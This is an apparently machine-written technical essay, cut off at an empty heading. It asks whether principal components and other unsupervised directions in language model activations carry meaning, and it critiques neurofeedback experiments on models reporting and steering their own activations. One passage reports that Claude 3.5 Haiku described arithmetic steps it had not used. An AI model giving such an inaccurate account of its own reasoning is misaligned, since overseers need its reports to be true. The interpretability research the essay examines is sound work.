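# Whether unsupervised directions in model activations carry interpretable meaning

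## Directions in activation space and what it means for one to carry meaning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers whose meanings no programmer chose. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and look for directions in that space that match something recognisable, such as the language of a text or its mood. Many researchers assume that a direction along which the numbers vary only a little has no clear meaning.

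The assumption that some directions lack interpretable meaning matters mostly because of an argument about self-knowledge. If a direction means nothing in the text, but a model still correctly reports how far its internal state lies along it, the wording can't have given the answer away, so the model seems to be using its internal state. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, asked models for such reports, partly on directions that in their view lacked clear semantic interpretability. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, single out this assumption and use a test that doesn't depend on it.

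Philosophers call this ability privileged access, meaning a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a strict version in language models: an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity, and the model can access it because its internal states encode it. Singh and colleagues raise the possibility that the supposedly empty direction tracks something simple, such as sentence length. If it does, an observer could recover the quantity by counting words, and a correct report from the model would no longer be evidence of introspection.

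### Activations, directions and scores

An activation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a model computes at a given layer for one token (a word or part of a word). In the basic version of BERT, an early Google language model, each activation has 768 numbers. To get a single vector for a whole sentence, researchers often average the activations of its tokens.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector that researchers call the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a stored vector for that token plus information about its position, with no influence yet from the surrounding words. Each layer then adds its output to the vector it receives:

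$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{output of layer } l$$

Since every layer writes into the same running vector, it makes sense to follow one direction from layer to layer.

A direction, or axis, is a vector of length 1 in this space. To project an activation onto it, multiply the matching entries and add up the products. The result is one number, the score. Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A sentence with the activation (2, −1, 4) scores

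$$0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 4 = 4.4$$

A sentence with the activation (6, 9, 1) also scores 3.6 + 0 + 0.8 = 4.4. The two activations differ in every entry but get the same score because a projection keeps only the position along one line. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares each direction to a slider, with each text setting thousands of sliders at once.

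The usual reason to expect a direction to carry meaning is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace part of its appeal to an older finding about word vectors: subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. They also collect counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle takes up a plane, and no single direction in that plane stands for "day of the week". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that finding a meaningful subspace doesn't by itself give a meaning to each direction inside it. Even where the hypothesis holds, it doesn't imply that every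 direction represents a feature.

### Where the directions come from

To find a supervised direction, researchers label each sentence, for example as morally acceptable or not, and train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict the label from the activation. The probe's weights form the direction. Its meaning comes from the labels, so researchers can shuffle the labels before training to get a direction that tracks no intended concept.

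Unsupervised directions are computed from the activations alone or, in the extreme case, from no data at all. The most common method is principal component analysis. The activations of several hundred sentences form a cloud of points, and the first principal component is the direction in which that cloud spreads out most, as measured by variance. Each component after the first is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the previous ones. "Later" components are those with high numbers and little variance, though there is no agreed point at which they begin. Nothing in the procedure is specific to language, and it works equally well on other numerical data, such as rainfall figures.

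Independent component analysis drops the right angles and looks instead for directions whose scores are as statistically independent of one another as possible.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers at Anthropic found one such direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it pushed the model's writing towards the bridge. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions because many researchers suspect superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other. Principal components are always at right angles, and there are at most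 as many of them as dimensions, so under superposition there are too few for each feature to have its own.

Random directions do not depend on the data. They are a useful baseline that a more carefully chosen direction has to beat.

### Three claims about content

Someone who says that a direction "carries semantic content" might be claiming any of these:

- The direction is describable: a short description predicts which new inputs score high on it. "New" is important, because anyone can write a description that fits the sentences they have just read.
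- Some property of the text is decodable from it: the score lets someone predict the property.
- The direction is causally used: changing the activation along it changes the model's output in a consistent way.

Describability more or less implies decodability. If "legal text" predicts high scores, then a high score is evidence of legal text. But a direction can be decodable without being describable. Its score might shift slightly with formality, sentence length and twenty other traits, and so predict each of them better than chance, even though no short phrase describes the texts that score high.

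A direction can pass the tests for describability and decodability but fail the test for causal use. Suppose texts in British spelling score high on a direction. The description "British spelling" picks out the high scorers in a fresh batch, so the direction is describable. The score separates British from American texts nine times out of ten, so spelling is decodable from it. An experimenter then pushes the activation a long way along this direction while the model is writing. The model's spelling of words like "colour" does not change, because its later layers get the spelling from somewhere else.

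The example is invented, but researchers have found the same split in trained models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a model that had to answer "True" or "False", and compared the SAE features most aligned with a probe's weights with the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Interventions on each group, with random features as controls, suggested that many of the features behind the probe's predictions were readouts, meaning that they predicted the behaviour without driving it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives a reason to expect this. Many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, so accuracy alone isn't enough to identify which direction, if any, the model uses.

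The split runs the other way too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) looked at image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions flipped the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count from those positions. In the final layer probes recovered the count well, and swapping had no effect. (The experiment concerns whole tokens in image models, so it supports the general distinction better than any claim about single directions in text.)

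One theoretical result seems to conflict with this. Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with the right way of measuring angles, a single geometry can describe both measuring a concept with a probe and changing it by adding a vector. Lee and colleagues reply that the proof covers only the last layer and only concepts that word pairs such as "king" and "queen" can define, whereas much of the research on probing concerns middle layers. They want every claim to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and to say whether it concerns how the model forms a representation or how it uses one. Shi and colleagues go further and grade claims about features on six levels, with decodability at the lowest two and causal use at the fifth.

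The argument about looking inward depends on something close to the reverse of decodability, namely whether someone who has only the text can predict the score. Anyone who also has the model's weights can always compute the score, because the text and weights together fix every activation. The strict condition from Aoki and colleagues therefore only matters for an observer who has the text but not the weights. Such an observer can predict the score for a direction even if nobody has managed to describe that direction in words.

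### Content without a word for it

Some directions may well carry meaning that people can't readily describe, because a description depends on the describer's vocabulary and a model's activations need not be organised around human vocabulary. Lee and colleagues recount a case where researchers started with the wrong terms. They used linear probes on the activations of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. Anyone who had tried only the black and white probes might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

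In the Othello case, a suitable description existed and someone found it. A model that predicts text could just as easily sort sentences by some blend of grammar, topic and likely continuation that no human language has a word for. It's hard to say how common this is, because people can't describe the cases that would settle it. But the possibility makes a failed search for a description fairly weak evidence that a direction carries no meaning.

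### Two ways to be wrong

Researchers can mistake a meaningful direction for an empty one if they choose a poor property to test, as in the Othello case, or a poor decoder. Shi and colleagues analyze a model that must store two features in one dimension. Suppose the features are "written in French" and "mentions a dog". A text scores +1 if it has only the French feature, −1 if it has only the dog feature, and 0 if it has neither or both. A linear predictor can explain only half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. A rule that treats positive scores as French and negative scores as dogs explains about 95% if each feature appears independently in one text in twenty. So a mediocre result from a linear probe doesn't show that the content is missing.

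People easily make the opposite error of calling an empty direction meaningful. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets held the ten sentences that scored highest on a random direction, and others held ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators didn't know which was which. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions, against 14% of the randomly drawn ones. They found one in 80% of the sets from single neurons, no more often than for random directions.

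This is partly because BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the far end of almost any direction will land among sentences that have something in common. The patterns didn't carry over between collections of text. One neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs in a set of Quora questions, and about dated historical events in a set from Wikipedia. Calling such a pattern "empty" is perhaps a little harsh, because a description of it might hold up on new sentences from the same collection and fail everywhere else. But someone who read only the Quora list would have been wrong to take songs as the neuron's general meaning. Automated scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

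A researcher can show that a direction is meaningful by finding one property that holds up on new text, but showing that it is empty requires ruling out every property, including surface traits, properties that only a nonlinear decoder would recover, and properties without a name. The argument that models introspect requires showing that directions are empty. Ji-An and colleagues inferred that most principal components lack clear meaning because they overlap little with a probe for morality, but that overlap is evidence about one property at most.

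## What principal component analysis puts into the later components

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance rather than meaning, and either can be high when the other is low. A component's late position in the ranking is therefore not a good reason to expect it to carry little meaning, though it might seem a better reason than low overlap with one probe.

### The procedure

Take the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of $n$ sentences, each a list of $d$ numbers. The researcher first centres them, which means computing the average activation $\bar{x}$ and subtracting it from each one, and then forms the covariance matrix:

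$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top$$

This is a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each of the $d$ numbers, and the other entries measure how far each pair of numbers rises and falls together. For any direction $w$ of length 1, the variance of the scores along $w$ is $w^\top C w$. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions that $C$ stretches without turning:

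$$C v_j = \lambda_j v_j, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d \ge 0$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the scores along component $j$. Dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of variance that the component explains. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) note in *Principal component analysis*. The sign of each component is arbitrary because $-v_j$ satisfies the same equation as $v_j$, so the "high" and "low" ends can swap from one run to the next.

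These steps use the sentences only through the entries of $C$, so none of them refers to meaning. The ranking also depends on scale. Multiplying every score along some direction by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred and might move the direction from component 300 to component 1, even though a reader could learn exactly as much from the scores as before.

### Rare features and noise

Suppose a feature works like a switch. With probability $p$ it is on and adds $s$ to the score along its own direction, and otherwise it adds nothing. The average contribution is $ps$ and the average squared contribution is $ps^2$, so the variance is

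$$ps^2 - (ps)^2 = p(1-p)s^2$$

A feature present in half of all inputs at strength 1 has a variance of 0.25, and one present in 1% of inputs at strength 2 has a variance of about 0.04. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a variance of 0.09. If each of these lies along its own direction, orthogonal to the others, principal component analysis ranks the noise above the rare feature.

The rare feature is still easy to detect when it is on, because it is then twice as strong as the common feature and more than six times the standard deviation of the noise. It comes last only because it is usually off, and it would rank above the noise if it appeared in about 2.3% of inputs. A small eigenvalue could therefore belong to a weak signal that is always present or a strong one that is rarely present, and the eigenvalue alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

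Averaging over a sentence makes this worse for features of single words. If a feature is on for one token in a sentence of twenty, its strength in the average is a twentieth of its strength at that token, so its variance falls by a factor of 400. The variance of noise that is independent from token to token falls only by a factor of 20. A feature of the whole sentence, such as its language, loses no variance. Ji-An and colleagues computed their components from sentence averages, which should push word-level features towards the later components.

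### Features that are not at right angles

The switches above had perpendicular directions, so each component could match one of them. Now take two independent features with the same variance $v$ whose directions $a$ and $b$ are 60 degrees apart. Both vectors have length 1, so $a \cdot b = 0.5$. The covariance matrix is $C = v(aa^\top + bb^\top)$, and multiplying it by the sum and the difference of the two directions gives

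$$C(a+b) = 1.5v\,(a+b), \qquad C(a-b) = 0.5v\,(a-b)$$

The components therefore lie along the sum and the difference, with variances $1.5v$ and $0.5v$, and neither of them is either feature.

If the two features are "in the past tense" and "about money", each with strength 1 when it is on, then before centring, a text with only one of them scores about 0.87 on the first component, and a text with both scores about 1.73. On the second component, a past-tense text that isn't about money scores 0.5, a text about money in another tense scores −0.5, and a text with both features or neither scores 0. The top scorers on the second component would be past-tense texts that aren't about money. Someone reading them might well decide that the component had no clear meaning, though it is built entirely from two features that are easy to name.

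A model with only two features in a large space could avoid this by keeping them perpendicular. Under superposition, a model has more features than dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. The overlap causes little interference if the features are rarely active at the same time.

Principal component analysis cannot separate three features that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with equal variance $v$. Any axis in the plane is perpendicular to at most one of them, so its score mixes at least two. Even an axis along one feature gets a third of its variance from the other two. Every axis in the plane also has the same variance, $1.5v$, so the method has no basis for choosing one. If the features are rarely active, a plot of the activations would show three visible arms, but principal component analysis uses only the covariance matrix, which is the same as for a round cloud.

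A sparse autoencoder is more likely than principal component analysis to find the directions of individual features, because its training favours using few features at once. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) caution in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that when features are active very often, the learned directions may span the right subspace without lining up with the features in it.

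### Axes that turn with the sample

The three-feature plane has two equal eigenvalues, so any two perpendicular axes in it can serve as its principal components. Exactly equal eigenvalues are very unlikely in measured activations because of chance differences between sentences. But when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, those differences largely determine the directions of the axes.

Suppose the true variances along two uncorrelated directions are 1.01 and 0.99. In a sample of 600 sentences the two scores will have some accidental covariance $c$, typically around $1/\sqrt{600} \approx 0.04$. Ignoring other sampling errors, this turns the first component away from its true position by an angle

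$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\arctan\frac{2c}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\arctan\frac{0.08}{0.02} \approx 38^\circ$$

Another 600 sentences could easily have a chance covariance of −0.04, which would turn the first component 38 degrees the other way. Two researchers with equally good samples would then report first components 76 degrees apart. If the true variances were 2 and 1, the typical error would be only about 3 degrees. When the variances are nearly equal, a researcher would need roughly 320,000 sentences to estimate the first component to within about 5 degrees.

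Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved a general theorem of this kind in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, put it in a form that is easier to apply:

$$\sin\theta_j \le \frac{2\,\lVert\hat{C}-C\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle between the true component $j$ and its estimate, $C$ is the true covariance matrix, and $\hat{C}$ is its sample estimate. The numerator is twice the sampling error, which is the largest factor by which $\hat{C}-C$ can stretch a vector. The denominator is the eigenvalue gap, the distance from $\lambda_j$ to the nearest other eigenvalue. If the sampling error is 0.01 and the gap is 0.1, the sine is at most 0.2, so the estimate is within about 12 degrees of the true component. If the gap is 0.002, the bound is 10, and since a sine can't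 exceed 1, the theorem puts no limit on the angle.

When the bound allows any angle, the axis may still not have moved. But Yu and colleagues construct a case in which an error just over half the size of the gap between eigenvalues leaves the estimated directions at right angles to the true ones, so the bound isn't far too loose. Later components are especially vulnerable to such errors because hundreds of small eigenvalues fall within a narrow range, with tiny gaps between them.

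For components $r$ to $s$ taken together, the theorem's bound depends only on the eigenvalue gaps at the two ends of the group, so ties inside the group don't weaken it. For example, two nearly tied axes can rotate within their plane without moving the plane. The appendix to *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the original theorem was stated for subspaces to avoid the problems that repeated eigenvalues cause.

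### Six hundred sentences in 4,096 dimensions

Ji-An and colleagues fitted their components on 600 sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of short moral scenarios, and used components numbered up to 512. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of their main models, each activation has 4,096 dimensions. Centring the 600 activations makes them sum to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the other 599. They therefore span at most 599 dimensions, and at most 599 components can have nonzero variance in the sample. The remaining 3,497 directions all have zero sample variance, so PCA cannot order them.

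So component 512 is close to the last one the data can define, with at most 87 after it, even though the activations have 4,096 dimensions. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, 600 sentences cover only about 7% of the 8,192 activation dimensions.

Noise is also a bigger problem than it appeared in the earlier example. Suppose the activations were pure noise, with a variance of 0.09 in each of the 4,096 directions. The total variance would be about 369, divided among only 599 components. Each would have an average variance of 0.62, nearly seven times the true variance in any direction. The true eigenvalues would all be equal, but PCA on the sample would still rank the components from 1 to 599. Activations in trained models are much more structured than this, but the last components may be a good deal closer to pure noise than the first.

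Component 512 still gives every new sentence a definite score, because the axis is a fixed vector once the researcher has fitted it. Ji-An and colleagues ran their experiments on a separate set of 600 sentences, so their labels were well defined. But a researcher who started from another 600 scenarios could get a quite different direction and also call it component 512. A finding that "component 512" means nothing, or that a model can report it, would then apply only to the vector tested, even if another has the same number.

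### What fills the first component

In many models, the first component mostly captures something other than the main themes of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured activations token by token in the middle layers of ten models and found that the first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

Researchers trace the direction with the most variance to massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), these values arise early in the network, then barely change from layer to layer, and act as constants that don't depend on the input. They typically occur at the first token of the text. Setting even the largest few to zero makes the model collapse. Researchers connect them with attention sinks,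 tokens that attract a lot of the model's attention whatever the text is about. This direction is therefore essential to the model but contains very little information about what a text says.

The first component's large share of the variance comes from training and varies by layer. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Delisle and Tan found that the first component explained 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 4, where the second explained less than 1%. The first component's share fell back to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout.

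The first component's share of the variance also depends on which tokens the researcher includes. The table shows this share in Delisle and Tan's measurements, before and after dropping the first token of each text and refitting.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

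In GPT-2 and Llama, the first component mainly separates the first token from the others. In Pythia and Qwen, large values also occur at other tokens, so dropping the first token barely reduces the first component's share of the variance. Even in Llama, the result depends on the special start token that the software normally adds. When Delisle and Tan switched it off, the first component still held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position.

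If the first component in Qwen holds 99.87% of the variance, everything else the model represents at that layer has to fit into the other 0.13%. A component with 0.01% of the total then has about 8% of what is left, so a small share of the total doesn't make a component negligible. Delisle and Tan found that the first component also distorts the usual quality score for sparse autoencoders. Their autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

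If researchers apply principal component analysis to sentence averages instead of single tokens, the start token could make the first component roughly track sentence length. Suppose the start token has a nearly constant value of 1,000 along some direction, and the other tokens have values close to zero. It adds 100 to the average of a ten-token sentence and 50 to the average of a twenty-token one, so differences between sentences along that direction would mostly reflect their length. This can happen only if the researchers include the start token in the average.

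Position in the text might also fill the top components, since every token has one. Sun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found directions whose scores track the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. But the evidence that these position directions dominate the variance is weak. Apart from one pair of autoencoder directions that reconstructs most of the first component, the directions they examined lay largely outside the top five components. They also found that the directions aligned with the top component generally had no obvious interpretation, so high variance doesn't make a component easy to describe either.

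### Low variance and prediction

A version of this problem arises in principal component regression, where a researcher with too many predictors replaces them with their first few principal components and predicts the outcome from those. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) warned of a growing "misconception" that low-variance components are very rarely useful. He gave four examples, three of them already in the literature, to show that these components can be as important as high-variance ones.

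The explanation is that the components are fixed before the outcome comes into it, so nothing forces the outcome to depend on the leading ones. The two features at 60 degrees make the point neatly. The share of a feature's variance that a component predicts is the squared correlation between them, which here is

$$r^2 = \frac{v\cos^2\theta}{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the feature and the component. The first component is 30 degrees from "past tense" and has variance $1.5v$, so $r^2 = 0.75/1.5 = 0.5$. The second is 60 degrees away and has variance $0.5v$, so $r^2 = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. The first component has three times the variance of the second, but each predicts exactly half of the feature. If a text has just one of the two features and the task is to say which, the first component is no use at all, and the second gives the answer every time.

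Jolliffe showed that small components can matter, but not how often they do in language models. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study in which Saraswatula and Klindt whitened activations before training sparse autoencoders, rescaling them so that every component had about the same variance. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations less faithfully, but small sets of their features predicted labels better. This improvement may mean that the low-variance components held useful content, but whitening also shrinks the huge first component, which might explain the improvement instead.

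### A late axis and the space around it

The mathematics has very different implications for two versions of the assumption about later components. The modest version is that a particular late axis, such as component 512, probably has no short description that would still fit if the sample changed. That seems likely to be right. The axis is probably a mixture of several features and some noise, and its exact position depends heavily on which sentences the researcher happened to pick. This is a better reason for doubt than a low overlap with a morality probe, since it doesn't depend on any one property.

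The bolder version is that the later components contain nothing meaningful, and none of the arguments above support it. Suppose there is a clear gap in the eigenvalues after component 10, and the sampling error is small by comparison. Then the first ten components together span a stable subspace. So do all the rest together, because they span everything at right angles to it. Individual axes in that remainder may be arbitrary, but a linear probe trained on all of its scores at once will do equally well whichever axes the researcher uses, since turning the axes only rewrites the same information. (A narrow group such as components 500 to 524 is riskier. With 600 sentences, the gaps at its two ends are probably far too small to hold it in place.)

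There is also some direct evidence that meaning can belong to combinations of axes. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) applies singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to an idealised model trained to predict the next word. In a small set of sentences about organisms and their attributes, the first dimension separated plants from animals. The second separated mammals from other animals, but among the attributes of plants it contrasted growth with reproduction, so it had no single meaning. The clearest categories came from patterns of signs across several dimensions. The sign on one dimension identified animals, adding a second narrowed them to mammals, and adding a third narrowed them to cats. Naming axes one at a time can therefore miss categories, although these were leading dimensions in a simplified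 setting, and the result doesn't show that late components in a full-sized model work this way.

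## How the neurofeedback experiments used principal components

Neurofeedback is a technique from neuroscience for teaching people to influence their own brain activity. In an experiment on fear, a subject might look at pictures of spiders while equipment records the brain's response and converts it into a fear score, which the subject sees immediately. The subject then tries to lower the score by any mental means. Ji-An and colleagues adapted the technique to language models by replacing the fear score with the score on a chosen direction in activation space. Most of the directions they chose were principal components.

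Ji-An and colleagues were motivated by earlier research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model relied partly on an internal mechanism for sums near 92, but when asked how it got the answer, it described steps it hadn't used. On another problem, its description was accurate. The researchers wanted to measure how well a model can report or change any internal quantity they chose. They call this ability metacognition, a term from psychology for monitoring one's own thinking.

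### From a sentence to a label

The 1,200 scenarios from ETHICS each describe, in the first person, a morally acceptable or unacceptable action or intention. Half were used to find the axes and the other half for the experiments. The models came from two open families, Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (up to 7 billion).

For each sentence, the researchers took the average activation $\bar{h}$ at one layer and compared its score on an axis $w$ with a threshold $\theta$:

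$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w^\top \bar{h} \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each label shows whether a sentence's score is above or below the median, so half the sentences get each label and random guessing is right half the time. Labels with eight levels instead of two gave similar results.

A prompt contains up to 256 sentences with their labels, all computed from the same axis at the same layer. The instructions tell the model that each numeric label measures the activation of its "brain" as it speaks, and ask it to work out how. They don't identify the axis, and the user's message before each sentence gives no hint of it because it is always a neutral request to say something.

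The team used eight axes at each layer. One was the morality probe, a logistic regression trained on the dataset's labels. The others were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512.

### Reporting the label

In the reporting task, the researchers give the model a new sentence after the labelled examples, and the model has to predict the sentence's label. They compare how strongly the model predicts "1" and "0" at the label's position and take the stronger prediction as its answer.

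In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose with the number of examples on every axis. It rose fastest on the morality probe, where it also levelled off higher than on any principal component. Accuracy was higher on the earlier components than on the later ones. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that both meaning and variance affect how well a model can report a direction. Accuracy on each component also varied from layer to layer in a way that the component's overlap with the probe didn't explain, so they suspect that other factors matter too. The conference version of the paper repeats the experiments on datasets about true and false statements, happy and sad emotions, and sycophancy (telling users what they already believe).

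Ji-An and colleagues also compared the model with an "ideal observer", a logistic regression that receives the full activations as data. The observer did much better than the model on the principal components. They take the gap to mean that the information is present in the model but that the model can report only part of it. This seems reasonable, but the observer also has an easier task, because it gets each activation as a list of numbers, whereas the model has to infer the right axis from at most 256 yes-or-no labels in a prompt.

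The advantage of the early components would appear in almost any system that learns from examples. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear rule to limited data, penalises large weights. If the components are uncorrelated in the sample, it keeps this share of the correct weight on a component with variance $\lambda$:

$$\frac{n\lambda}{n\lambda + \rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. With 256 examples and a penalty of 1, it keeps 99.6% of the weight on a component with variance 1, but only about 20% on one with variance 0.001. A statistics program that received the activations as a spreadsheet would therefore find early components easier as well, and nobody would say that the program was introspecting.

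### Shifting the score

In the control tasks, the model gets the same kind of examples, followed by an instruction to imitate one of the labels. For "explicit control", it writes its own sentence without copying the examples. For "implicit control", the researchers supply a sentence from the dataset, so the model can't choose the words. The activations for that sentence can still change because each token's activation depends on the text before it, including the instruction.

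The size of the effect is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores in the two conditions divided by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s}$$

If sentences score 2 on average when the model imitates label 1 and 0.5 when it imitates label 0, and the standard deviation within each condition is 1, then $d$ is 1.5. The researchers also ran versions with the labels swapped, so the sentences marked 1 in one prompt were marked 0 in another. This keeps a model's general reaction to the digit "1" from being counted as control.

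Explicit control was strongest on the morality probe. It was stronger on early components, such as component 2, than on late ones, such as component 512, and generally improved with more examples. Implicit control followed a similar pattern, but its effects were much smaller and close to zero in early layers. Control over the probe axis tended to be greater in larger models and deeper layers. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the study, could sometimes push its scores on that axis beyond the range that sentences normally produce.

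A prompt aimed at one axis might also move others. To measure this, Ji-An and colleagues define control precision as the effect on the target axis divided by the average effect across all the component axes, ignoring signs:

$$\text{precision}(g) = \frac{|d_g|}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|d_k|}$$

Here $g$ is the target component and $K$ is the number of components in the average. A precision of 2 means the target moved twice as far as the average component. For explicit control, average precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. Precision was lower for implicit control, but it also fell below 1 between components 32 and 128. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the space a model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in its activations.

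A precision below 1 indicates more than a failure of control, because a prompt with no effect would score about 1. If each condition has 100 runs, chance alone gives $|d|$ an average of about 0.11 on every axis, including the target, so the ratio is about 1. Prompts aimed at the late components must therefore have moved other axes more than their targets. Consistent with this, Ji-An and colleagues found that prompts aimed at a late component were usually worse at moving it than prompts aimed at something else.

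Accidental patterns in the examples could explain this. Across 256 sentences, the labels for component 512 will typically correlate by chance at about 0.06 with any unrelated feature, and with hundreds of features, a few correlations will exceed 0.15. A model might pick up one of those features from the examples and imitate it.

The estimate of 32 to 128 dimensions is less certain than the measurements behind it. Suppose a model can do only one thing, such as write more warmly, and that this shifts each of the first 32 components by the same $d$ and leaves the other 480 unchanged. Ignoring noise, the average effect over all 512 components is $d/16$, so each of the first 32 gets a precision of 16. By the same reasoning, the controllable space would have at least 32 dimensions, but this model controls only one. The cut-off measures roughly how far down the list a prompt can still move its target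 component more than it moves the average component, not how many things a model can control independently.

### What low overlap with the morality probe shows

Ji-An and colleagues treat the probe as the axis with a clear meaning and the components as axes that explain different amounts of variance. In support, they note that most components overlap little or not at all with the probe, "suggesting the lack of clear semantic interpretability".

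The natural measure of overlap between two axes is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Let $w$ be any axis of length 1, such as the probe, and let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the principal components. Because the components are at right angles to one another, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\sum_j \cos^2(w, v_j) \le 1$$

with equality if the components span the whole space. The probe therefore has a fixed budget of overlap to divide among all the components. A cosine of 0.5 uses up a quarter of it, so at most four components can reach 0.5, whatever the model and whatever the probe. The table applies the same rule to other cut-offs, for the 599 components that 600 sentences can define.

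| Size of cosine | Most components that can reach it | Components that must fall below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | at least 595 of 599 |
| 0.3 | 11 | at least 588 of 599 |
| 0.2 | 25 | at least 574 of 599 |
| 0.1 | 100 | at least 499 of 599 |

Any direction would therefore have had low overlap with most components, whether it came from a probe for grammar or was chosen at random. The forum post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* makes the related point that independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is about 1/64, or 0.016.

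A model with perfectly readable components would fail the overlap test too. Its 599 components might each measure a different property, such as sentence length, verb tense or whether the text is about money, with morality as component 40. The morality probe would then lie exactly along component 40 and at right angles to the other 598. Judged by their overlap with the probe, those 598 would lack clear meaning, even though each can be described in one line. In general, the better the probe matches one component, the less it can overlap with the rest.

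Low overlap with the morality probe can be evidence that a component doesn't represent morality. If a component has very low variance and is nearly at right angles to the probe, it contributes almost nothing to the probe's score, so it probably doesn't measure morality as the probe defines it. It could still represent topic, length, tense or anything else that varies between sentences.

For high-variance components, low overlap doesn't exclude even morality. If scores on different components are uncorrelated, the correlation between component $j$ and the probe's score is

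$$r_j = \frac{c_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}}{\sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2\lambda_k}}$$

where $c_j$ is the cosine between the component and the probe, and $\lambda_j$ is the component's variance. Suppose the first component has a variance of 100 and a cosine of only 0.1 with the probe, while all the others have a variance of 0.1. The first component contributes $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ to the variance of the probe's score, and the others together contribute about 0.1. The correlation is then about 0.95. The two axes are 84 degrees apart, yet someone who knew a sentence's score on the first component could predict the probe's score almost perfectly.

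The probe is also an imperfect stand-in for morality. With 600 sentences and 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Since many directions fit equally well, some of the low overlap may be due to which one the fitting happened to produce.

### What the assumption is for

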